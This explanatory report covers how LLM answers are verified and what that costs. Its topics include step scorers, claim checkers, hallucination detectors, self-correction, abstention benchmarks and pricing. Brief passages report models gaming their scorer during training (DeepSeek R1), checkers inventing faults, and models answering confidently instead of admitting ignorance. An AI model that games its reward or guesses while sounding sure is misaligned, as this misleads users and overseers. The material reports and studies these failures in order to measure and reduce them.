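Much reasoning is hard to translate into formal rules, so researchers have trained models to judge it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to competition maths problems. They used these labels to train a second model that estimates the probability pᵢ that step i is correct. The score of a solution with n steps is

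score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A single bad step can give a solution a low score. If ten steps each have a probability of 0.95, the score is their product, 0.60. If one of them drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.06.

The generating model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The solution with the highest score was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one picked by a scorer trained only on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. Problems of this kind no longer need such selection. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, GPT-5.2 scored 90.4% on maths questions without it.

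Human labels are expensive, so later projects generated them automatically. A program has the model continue several times from a given step and counts how often the continuations reach the right answer. This measures whether a step tends to lead to a correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct, so a wrong step gets a good score if the model usually recovers from it.

*ProcessBench* (2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested whether scorers could find the first wrong step in a solution. Most existing scorers did poorly on problems harder than those they had trained on, and general models prompted to criticise each step did better. DeepSeek tried step scoring while developing R1 but gave it up after finding that steps are hard to define outside narrow tasks and that a model in training learns to exploit the scorer's weaknesses.

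More recent checkers reason about a solution before they score it. In DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, the checker reads a whole proof, describes any faults and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A checker trained only to give the right score could support a low score with faults that aren't in the proof, so DeepSeek added a second check on whether the faults are real. Reasoning through a solution makes the checker more like a human examiner, but it also allows the checker to make the same kinds of mistake as the model it checks.

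### Checking claims against sources

A maths solution usually contains everything a checker needs, whereas a factual claim has to match something outside the answer. Suppose the chatbot answers, "You have seven days of leave left. You can carry over five of them, but you need your manager's written approval." A typical checker splits the answer into claims, searches for evidence on each and gives a verdict:

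| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The employee has seven days of leave left | Section 4: 25 days a year | Supported, given the 18 days in the question |
| The employee can carry over five days | Section 6: at most five unused days | Supported |
| Carrying over leave requires the manager's written approval | Nothing about approval | Not supported |

The system can then delete the last claim, mark it for the reader or search again.

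The checker can make mistakes at each stage. In the first, it has to replace "them" with "days of leave", since "You can carry over five of them" can't be checked on its own. It also has to keep any conditions attached to a claim. In the second, a poor search can miss the right section, and the checker may then reject a supported claim. The verdict can also require reasoning. A checker that only compares the first claim with section 4 will find 25 days instead of seven and may report a contradiction.

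#### How well detectors agree with people

Fan and colleagues' judge, which works in much this way, agreed with two human reviewers on 87.9% of its verdicts about support. Other detectors have done worse on harder material. Tamber and colleagues tested several on FaithBench, which contains ten summaries of each of 75 articles. Earlier detectors had disagreed most on these articles, so they are harder than average. The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good summaries a detector accepts and the share of bad ones it rejects. Guessing would score 50%.

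The best existing detector was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a balanced accuracy of 68.8%. It reached 84.0% with FaithJudge, a prompt that includes the other nine summaries of the same article, with people's notes on their errors. With this prompt, it rejected 322 of 396 bad summaries and accepted 176 of 203 good ones. Adding the votes of three other models lowered the balanced accuracy to 80.2%.

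Labelled examples help a great deal, but FaithJudge needs them for the same article it is checking. This is practical for a benchmark that reuses the same articles for every new model. A company could similarly label answers to its 50 most common questions, but not to a question nobody has asked before.

FaithJudge had particular trouble with statements that were true but absent from the article. Such statements were the worst problem people found in 84 summaries, and FaithJudge accepted 50 of those summaries. Accepting them is a mistake only if the checker is supposed to test whether the article supports a statement, rather than whether the statement is true.

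*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on answers to questions about supplied texts, some as long as 94,000 characters. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers from three models. The errors occurred naturally, and people labelled them. An answer counts as bad if any sentence contradicts the text or has no basis in it.

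The best detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, with a carefully written prompt. It caught 82.1% of the bad answers (its recall), and 60.1% of the answers it flagged were bad (its precision). The usual summary of these two figures is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which here gives 0.694. Its overall accuracy was 74.9%, but a program that accepted every answer would have scored about 65%, because only about 35% of the answers were bad.

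Out of 100 such answers, the detector would correctly flag 29, wrongly flag 19 and miss six bad ones. In a system that makes fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. If only five answers in 100 were bad and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would flag four bad answers and 28 good ones. A company that blocked every flagged answer would then withhold seven good answers for each bad one.

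All the detectors did worse with long texts. Claude's F1 score was 0.712 for texts under 1,000 characters and 0.621 for those over 5,000. The score of a smaller model trained to detect errors fell from 0.725 to 0.504. A text of 5,000 characters is only a few pages long, so many company documents would fall into the harder group.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so a current model would probably do better. But the order of the options can also affect a model's judgement. When Gupta had GPT-4o choose the more useful of two explanations, it picked the first 83% of the time. The explanations appeared in both orders, so the first wasn't usually the better one.

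#### Artificial errors are easier to catch

The same trained detector that scored 0.663 on TRIVIA+ scored 0.996 on HaluEval, whose errors came from a model instructed to write wrong answers. Such errors look convincing to people but have patterns that a detector can learn. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that these errors formed a separate cluster when plotted by their embeddings, while natural errors were mixed in with the good answers.

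This matters for detectors that examine the model's internal state instead of its text. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, take the numbers that a model computes while writing an answer and combine them into one vector, a. They convert the retrieved passages into a second vector, d, and measure the distance between the two:

D = √((a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d))

Here Σ describes how much each coordinate of the difference normally varies and how the coordinates vary together. If they vary independently, the formula divides each coordinate's difference by its usual spread before combining them. Suppose a and d differ by 0.5 in each of two coordinates, whose usual spreads are 1 and 0.1. The differences become 0.5 and 5, so D = √(0.25 + 25) = 5.02, and nearly all of it comes from the coordinate that normally varies less. The system flags an answer when D exceeds a threshold set with 200 labelled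 examples.

On biomedical questions answered by Llama 3 8B, LatentAudit gave a randomly chosen bad answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one 94.2% of the time, almost as often as a GPT-4o judge did (94.8%). LatentAudit takes under a millisecond per answer, but it requires access to the model's internal computation, so a company can't use it with a model it reaches only through an API.

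The result is less impressive than it looks because Yu and colleagues created the bad examples by replacing the retrieved passages with contradictory ones, and complete disagreement between an answer and a passage may be easy to detect. In a harder test, some passages were on the right topic but only partly supported the answer. On questions that require several facts, the scores for telling these answers from good ones fell to between 0.82 and 0.86. Partial support is common in real answers, as in the example with the manager's approval, so LatentAudit still needs to be tested on natural errors like those in TRIVIA+.

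### Asking the model to check itself

The cheapest checker is the model that wrote the answer. In chain-of-verification, which Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2023, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to test the facts in it, answers them and then revises the draft. If the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, for example, the model might write the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", answer "Chicago" and remove her from the list. The method works best when the model answers the questions without the draft in its prompt, because otherwise it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes.

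With Llama 65B, the method cut the number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of correct names by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. The method relies on the model being better at answering short, direct questions than at compiling lists. If the model has learned the wrong birthplace for Clinton, the check will fail unless the system searches for the answer.

Reasoning is harder for a model to correct. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues told models to review their answers, find any problems and try again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies reported gains, but they used the known answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which isn't possible when the user doesn't already have the answer.

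A 2024 survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about prompting. It found that self-correction works when the model gets reliable outside feedback, and can also work after extensive training. For example, SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method from Google DeepMind, rewards a model for improving on its first attempt. Before this training, a second attempt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's maths score from 52.6% to 41.4%. After it, a second attempt raised the score from 60.0% to 64.4%.

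The 2023 finding therefore doesn't fully apply to current reasoning models, which learn in training to revise their work before they answer. Much of the gain from GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on maths problems may come from such revisions. But being able to revise its work doesn't make a model an independent judge of its finished answer. Zhao and colleagues found signs that GPT-OSS-20B settled on a date through its own reasoning, without new evidence, and reasoning models often repeat a wrong answer across several attempts.

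External feedback isn't always enough either. Gupta asked the models to rewrite each failed claim using the checker's error message. The share of claims that passed rose from 19.7% to 28.0% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 52.1% to 54.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet also made fewer claims the second time, so the average number of passing claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67. A second round of feedback brought no clear gain. The messages were accurate according to the rules, but Sonnet kept citing the wrong type of evidence.

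### Declining to answer

A system that can't repair a doubtful answer can withhold it, but deciding when to do so is difficult. In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) train a RAG model to answer a question if it can do so without passages or if the passages contain the answer, and to abstain otherwise. To check whether the model can answer without passages, they sample several answers and count how many are right. GPT-4o judges whether the passages contain the answer.

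In the last case, the training treats even the correct answer as worse than "I don't know", because the model could have reached it only by luck. This addresses Kalai and colleagues' complaint that ordinary grading rewards guesses. Shin and colleagues measure abstention with two shares:

abstention recall = justified abstentions / questions the system should decline

abstention precision = justified abstentions / all abstentions

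Suppose a chatbot should decline 20 of 100 questions. If it declines 25, including 15 of those 20, its recall is 75% and its precision is 60%. It has answered five questions it should have declined and refused ten it could have answered.

A company might choose a different rule for when a model should abstain. ERA lets the model answer from parametric knowledge when the passages don't help, but a chatbot that answers questions about leave should abstain in that case.

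#### What a hallucination rate of 4% means

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models abstain when they don't know something. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models have no sources or tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct answers, partly correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, then

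accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that got a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or a refusal. It therefore differs from the share of all questions answered wrongly and from the chance that a given answer is wrong.

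*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 update from Artificial Analysis, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have answered 22% of all questions wrongly. That is about 69% of the 32% it didn't get right.

For Gemini 4 Carbon, the published figures are a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If s is the net score and h the rate, both as fractions, then accuracy is (s + h)/(1 + h), or about 59%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It isn't among the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 46, so by the same formula its accuracy can't be much above 48%. These figures give the following picture:

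| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers to all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 48% | 4% | 2–4% |

Fable gives the most correct answers, but when it lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it usually answers anyway. Argon almost never answers in that case, but it gives fully correct answers to at most half of the questions.

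The net score subtracts one point for each error. If it subtracted three points instead, as in the earlier example of the 20% guess, Fable would score 68 − 3 × 22 = 2 and Carbon about 45. Someone who can easily check the answers might still prefer Fable.

A low hallucination rate doesn't always mean fewer wrong answers. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% but an accuracy of only 16%, so it gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84% of questions, or 22% of the total. Fable answered about the same share wrongly, but on a harder set of questions.

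The best models have improved since November 2025, when only three of 36 scored above zero, the score for refusing every question, and the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The newer version of the test removed the easiest questions, so the rise to 54 probably understates the improvement. But none of the questions come with passages, so the test doesn't measure how well a model abstains when given a misleading one. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates could be especially useful with search, since a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer instead of guessing.

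### How well people check cited answers

People produced the labels in most of these tests, but they make mistakes too. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained 18 people to label the sentences in TRIVIA+ and gave them detailed feedback. After two rounds, a single person's labels were about 77% accurate. When two people agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. The benchmark therefore uses several people's votes for each answer, and up to six in difficult cases. An untrained employee who checks a chatbot's answer alone is unlikely to do better on a long document.

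Most readers don't check. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed them an AI summary, they clicked on one of its sources in about 1% of visits. Some may not have cared much about the answer, so people probably check more often when an error would do more harm.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Yifan Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when the answers had citations, even random ones. People who opened the citations trusted the answers less. Citations therefore help readers who open them but may mislead those who treat their presence as a sign of quality.

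Even people with a professional duty to check sometimes fail to. Gupta mentions a public database that by mid-2026 had recorded over 1,400 court decisions about filings with AI hallucinations. In one case, a court penalised three lawyers from a large American firm for a motion in which eight of the nine cited cases didn't exist, which a search for the case names would have revealed.

A checker can reduce this work by showing people where to look, and exact quotations make each comparison faster. But reviewers may read only what the checker flags. The best detector on TRIVIA+ would leave 52 of every 100 answers unflagged, and six of those 52 would contain an error.

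## What do grounding and guided reasoning cost?

Companies that use a model through an API pay for each token, at one rate for input (the question, the instructions and any passages) and a higher rate for output (the answer and any reasoning before it). Grounding mostly adds input tokens, and guided reasoning mostly output tokens. Voting multiplies both, because each attempt processes the whole prompt again. Web searches often carry a fee too. These methods also make the user wait longer for an answer, and someone has to build the index, keep the documents current and deal with the answers that a checker flags.

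### One answer, step by step

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Suppose a company uses this model to explain its leave rules to an employee. The token counts here are illustrative, and real ones vary a great deal:

| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 200 | 400 | $0.0044 |
| One answer with 8,000 tokens of passages | 8,200 | 500 | $0.0214 |
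| Five reasoned attempts with the same passages | 5 × 8,200 | 5 × 3,000 | $0.232 |
| Checking 12 claims in the chosen answer | 12 × 3,000 | 12 × 300 | $0.108 |

The full procedure consists of the last two rows and costs $0.34 per question, about 77 times as much as the plain answer. For 10,000 questions a month, plain answers would cost $44, grounded ones $214 and the full procedure $3,400.

Grounding alone adds only 1.7 cents. The model's output makes up about a fifth of the tokens in the full procedure but more than half of the cost.

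The same imbalance is more extreme in agents, because they take many steps and process the earlier ones again each time. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, output was about 3% of the tokens but at least half of the cost at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. About 90% of the tokens were text the agent had already processed, for which the provider charges much less.

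### Ways to save

Reusing processed text in this way is called prompt caching. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges $2.50 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million each time a request reuses it. The five attempts all start with the same 8,200 tokens. If the first attempt stores them and the other four reuse them, the input costs 2.7 cents instead of 8.2.

Caching can even make it cheaper to include a whole document with every question than to search it for relevant passages. A 50,000-token handbook costs 10 cents per question at the ordinary rate but one cent from the cache, less than the 1.6 cents for 8,000 tokens of freshly retrieved passages. This works only for a chatbot busy enough to reuse the stored text before it expires. If questions come two hours apart, even the one-hour storage that Anthropic sells for $4 per million tokens is too short.

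A smaller model can do the checking. Claude Haiku 4.5 costs half as much as Sonnet 5.5, so using it would cut the cost of the 12 checks from 10.8 cents to 5.4 cents. But it may miss more errors or raise more false alarms, so the company should compare the two models on answers that people have already labelled.

The largest saving comes from using the full procedure selectively:

| Procedure | Average cost per question |
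|---|---|
| Full procedure for every question | $0.34 |
| The same, with caching for the attempts | $0.285 |
| The same, with caching and Haiku 4.5 as the checker | $0.231 |
| One grounded answer for every question, then the cheaper full procedure for one in ten | $0.045 |

Choosing the right tenth of the questions is difficult. A company could select them by topic, such as dismissal or sick pay, or make two cheap attempts at each question and continue only if the answers differ. The second method would miss many errors, because reasoning models often give the same wrong answer twice.

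The system can also stop before making every attempt. If the first three of five agree, the other two can't change the result of the vote, so skipping them saves money without reducing accuracy. The user may have to wait longer, though, because the system can't start all five at once.

### Searching and waiting

The cost of agentic search is harder to predict. Anthropic charges one cent per web search and counts the results as input again at each later step. If each of n searches adds r tokens, the total input from search results is

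r × (1 + 2 + … + n) = r × n(n + 1)/2

Anthropic estimates that an average web page has about 2,500 tokens, so a search that adds two pages adds 5,000. Ten such searches in a row use 275,000 input tokens, 55 times as many as one search, because the model processes the earlier results again after each new search. At Sonnet 5.5's ordinary rate, the ten searches cost 55 cents in tokens and 10 cents in search fees. Caching reduces the token cost to about 17 cents. A typical research paper in PDF form has about 125,000 tokens, which cost 25 cents each time the model processes them without caching.

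Delay depends on which steps can run at the same time. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, again an illustrative figure, the plain answer takes four seconds. The five reasoned attempts take 30 seconds if they run at the same time, or 150 seconds one after another. The 12 checks can't start until the answer is written, but they then take three seconds if they run together. An agent's searches often have to run in sequence, because each query depends on the results of the last one.

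Anthropic also charges more for faster answers. A million output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10 if the customer can wait for a batch, $20 at normal speed and $40 in fast mode. A company can therefore review its chatbot's past answers overnight at half the normal price, but batches are too slow for an employee waiting for a reply.

### Where more effort stops helping

Extra reasoning is worth paying for only while it improves the answer. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, four of the five programming tasks had success rates at or near the maximum at almost every level of effort. The exception was one of these four when the agent had only the original description of the problem, where it succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at both high and maximum effort. With a more structured description, the success rate was 99.6%, so a clearer request helped as much as more reasoning.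 Five tasks are too few to show how common this is, but rewriting a prompt once is cheaper than paying for extra reasoning on every question.

On factual questions, more reasoning can stop improving accuracy even earlier. Zhao and colleagues found that o4-mini wrote over eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. At Sonnet 5.5's price, going from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens of reasoning would add seven cents per question.

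More reasoning can also create more work for readers. On Fan and colleagues' legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 cited 734 different sources at low effort and 1,073 at high effort, while its hallucination rate hardly changed. A reader who checked every source would have 46% more to check.

More searches don't guarantee better results either, as the FACTS scores showed.

Voting is easier to judge by its cost per additional correct answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that a vote among eight attempts raised the accuracy of reasoning models by 1.1 percentage points. In the leave example, seven extra attempts would cost about $0.325 without caching. If the same gain applied there, each additional correct answer would cost $0.325/0.011, or about $30. Models without reasoning gained 3.5 points, so the figure for them would be about $9 if their attempts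 were the same length.

### People and upkeep

Fan and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of checking costs. Their judge cost about a third as much as one that used OpenAI's agentic search, and took roughly as long. For ten answers with about 120 claims, its searches cost 11 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent per claim. The rest of the cost was for GPT-5-mini, which did the judging.

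The cheaper judge was apparently no less accurate. The OpenAI version agreed with the human reviewers on 84.9% of verdicts about support. The cheaper judge's agreement rate was three percentage points higher, a difference of only three or four verdicts.

Human checking took much longer. The two postgraduate students who reviewed a similar number of claims needed "around 10 hours for both annotators", which could mean ten hours each or in total. Each student spent roughly two and a half to five minutes per claim. At that pace, checking 12 claims takes 30 to 60 minutes. At an assumed $40 an hour, that costs $20 to $40, about 60 to 120 times the cost of the full automated procedure. The students had to understand academic papers first, so checking claims against a staff handbook should be faster.

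Building or rebuilding the index also costs money, because every passage needs an embedding and overlapping passages add to the work. Upkeep may cost more than computing, since someone has to notice that the carry-over cap has changed and replace the old handbook. If this takes ten hours a month at $40 an hour, it adds 40 cents to each answer for a company with 1,000 questions a month, but only 0.4 cents for one with 100,000. A small company may spend more on keeping its sources current than on tokens.

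### Will falling prices solve the problem?

Tokens have become much cheaper. The price of a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

A price per token can be misleading, however, because newer models often write more tokens. *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of the research organisation Epoch AI, instead measures the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they found that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score at about $0.30 per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004.

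The cost of reaching a level of performance fell by 66% a quarter when that level was new, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Emberson and Roodman also warn that developers may train models specifically for such tests, and that users don't constantly switch to the cheapest model. A model that matches an older one on science questions may do worse on questions about a staff handbook, so a company has to test it before switching.

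Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a similar trend from prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They fitted the equation

log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

in which β₂ shows how the cost of a fixed level of performance changes. They used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. The cost fell about fivefold a year on GPQA Diamond and nearly twelvefold on competition maths. For software engineering, the estimate was also about fivefold, but it relied on only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval ran from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly 50%.

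Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. This can happen even as tokens get cheaper. If a token costs a tenth as much but a better score takes 100 times as many tokens, the better score costs ten times as much. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that performance improved only about half as fast when they held cost constant.

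Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline by analysing list prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The main index comes from the equation

log(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect

in which capability is an estimate from many benchmark scores. The month effects show how the price changes for a fixed level of capability. It fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The decline came from new models that were more capable than older ones at similar prices. Models already on sale became only about 7% cheaper a year. From January to July 2026, the index showed no clear change.

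Zhu couldn't establish whether the price per completed task had risen or fallen over time, because the data included only one measurement of how many tokens each model used per task. Zhu withdrew an earlier result on this question in the revised paper.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Emberson and Roodman follow the cheapest model at each performance level and count the tokens it uses, whereas Zhu averages over the models on sale and measures the price per token. Even for the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data, prices fell by only about 37% to 57% a year, compared with 92% in Emberson and Roodman's study. New models that need fewer tokens could explain some of the remaining gap, but the studies also cover different periods and performance levels.

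For a company, the saving depends on how it chooses its models. If each past trend continued for a year, the answer that now costs $0.34 would cost:

| Trend | Cost after a year |
|---|---|
| Cheapest model at a fixed level, from Emberson and Roodman | $0.03 |
| Cheapest model at a fixed level, from Gundlach and colleagues (5- to 10-fold) | $0.03–0.07 |
| Average price at a fixed level, from Zhu | $0.20 |
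| Same model as before, from Zhu | $0.32 |
| Best available model, from Gundlach and colleagues | $1.02–6.12 |

The table only illustrates how far apart the estimates are. Prices also depend on business decisions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), the company planned to raise the model's price from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15 in September, but cancelled the increase in August. At the higher rates, the $0.34 answer would cost $0.51.

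Some researchers think the rising cost of the best models is less worrying than it seems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the cost per task has risen because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as human labour on tasks they complete half the time. Someone still has to find out which attempts failed. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that harder tasks often need more steps. If companies respond to lower prices by giving models longer tasks, their bills may not fall. Gartner, a market research firm, expects the cost of running processes that rely on agents to rise more than fivefold by 2028, according to Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*.

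Cheaper tokens make the full procedure affordable for more questions. But they don't change its cost relative to a plain answer, because both costs fall by the same proportion. They also barely reduce the total cost of an answer that a person has to review. If the review costs $20, a 13-fold fall in token prices lowers the total from $20.34 to $20.03.

### When the spending pays

An extra safeguard is worth its price if

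(p₀ − p₁) × H > C

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a harmful error without and with the safeguard, H is the average harm of such an error in money, and C is the added cost, including people's time and the delay. Each safeguard needs its own calculation, because a cheap first step can pay for itself many times over while the next one loses money.

For the employee who wants the leave rules explained, suppose that any mistake comes to light when the leave system rejects the request, and that fixing it takes ten minutes of someone's time, or about $7. If grounding lowers the chance of an error from 30% to 5%, it saves 0.25 × $7 = $1.75 on average and costs an extra 1.7 cents. If the full procedure lowers the chance further, to 3%, it saves another 14 cents but costs another 32 cents, so it would be worth using only if an error cost more than about $16. An error could easily cost that much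 if nobody noticed it in time and the employee lost two days of leave.

False alarms can make a safeguard cost more than the tokens it uses. If five answers in 100 were bad, the best detector on TRIVIA+ would flag four of them along with 28 good ones. If checking each flagged answer took $7 of staff time, the company would spend $224 to prevent four errors worth $28.

The calculation is very different for a lawyer who uses a model to draft a court filing. Suppose a false citation would cost $20,000 in penalties, lost time and lost clients, and a grounded draft has a 10% chance of containing one. If the full procedure lowers this chance to 6%, it saves $800 on average for an extra 32 cents. The lawyer could then spend an hour checking 12 claims, at a cost of $300. If this lowers the chance from 6% to 1%, it saves another $1,000 on average. If the automated checks had already lowered the chance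 to 2%, the same hour would save only $200, less than it costs, although the lawyer would still have a professional duty to check.

The probabilities in these examples are invented, and benchmark error rates can't simply replace them. HalluHard counts a citation with a slightly wrong page range as a hallucination, but such a mistake rarely harms anyone. An average for H can also obscure a rare but severe error. Most mistakes by a medical assistant may be harmless, but one wrong dose of penicillin could do more damage than all the others together. A company should therefore estimate the chance and harm of its worst errors separately from the rest.

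Safeguards often benefit someone other than the person who pays for them. The developer of a medical assistant pays for the tokens used to check a dose, but the patient suffers most of the harm if the dose is wrong. If the developer counts only its own losses, such as refunds and lawsuits, it will reject some checks that are worth far more to patients than they cost.
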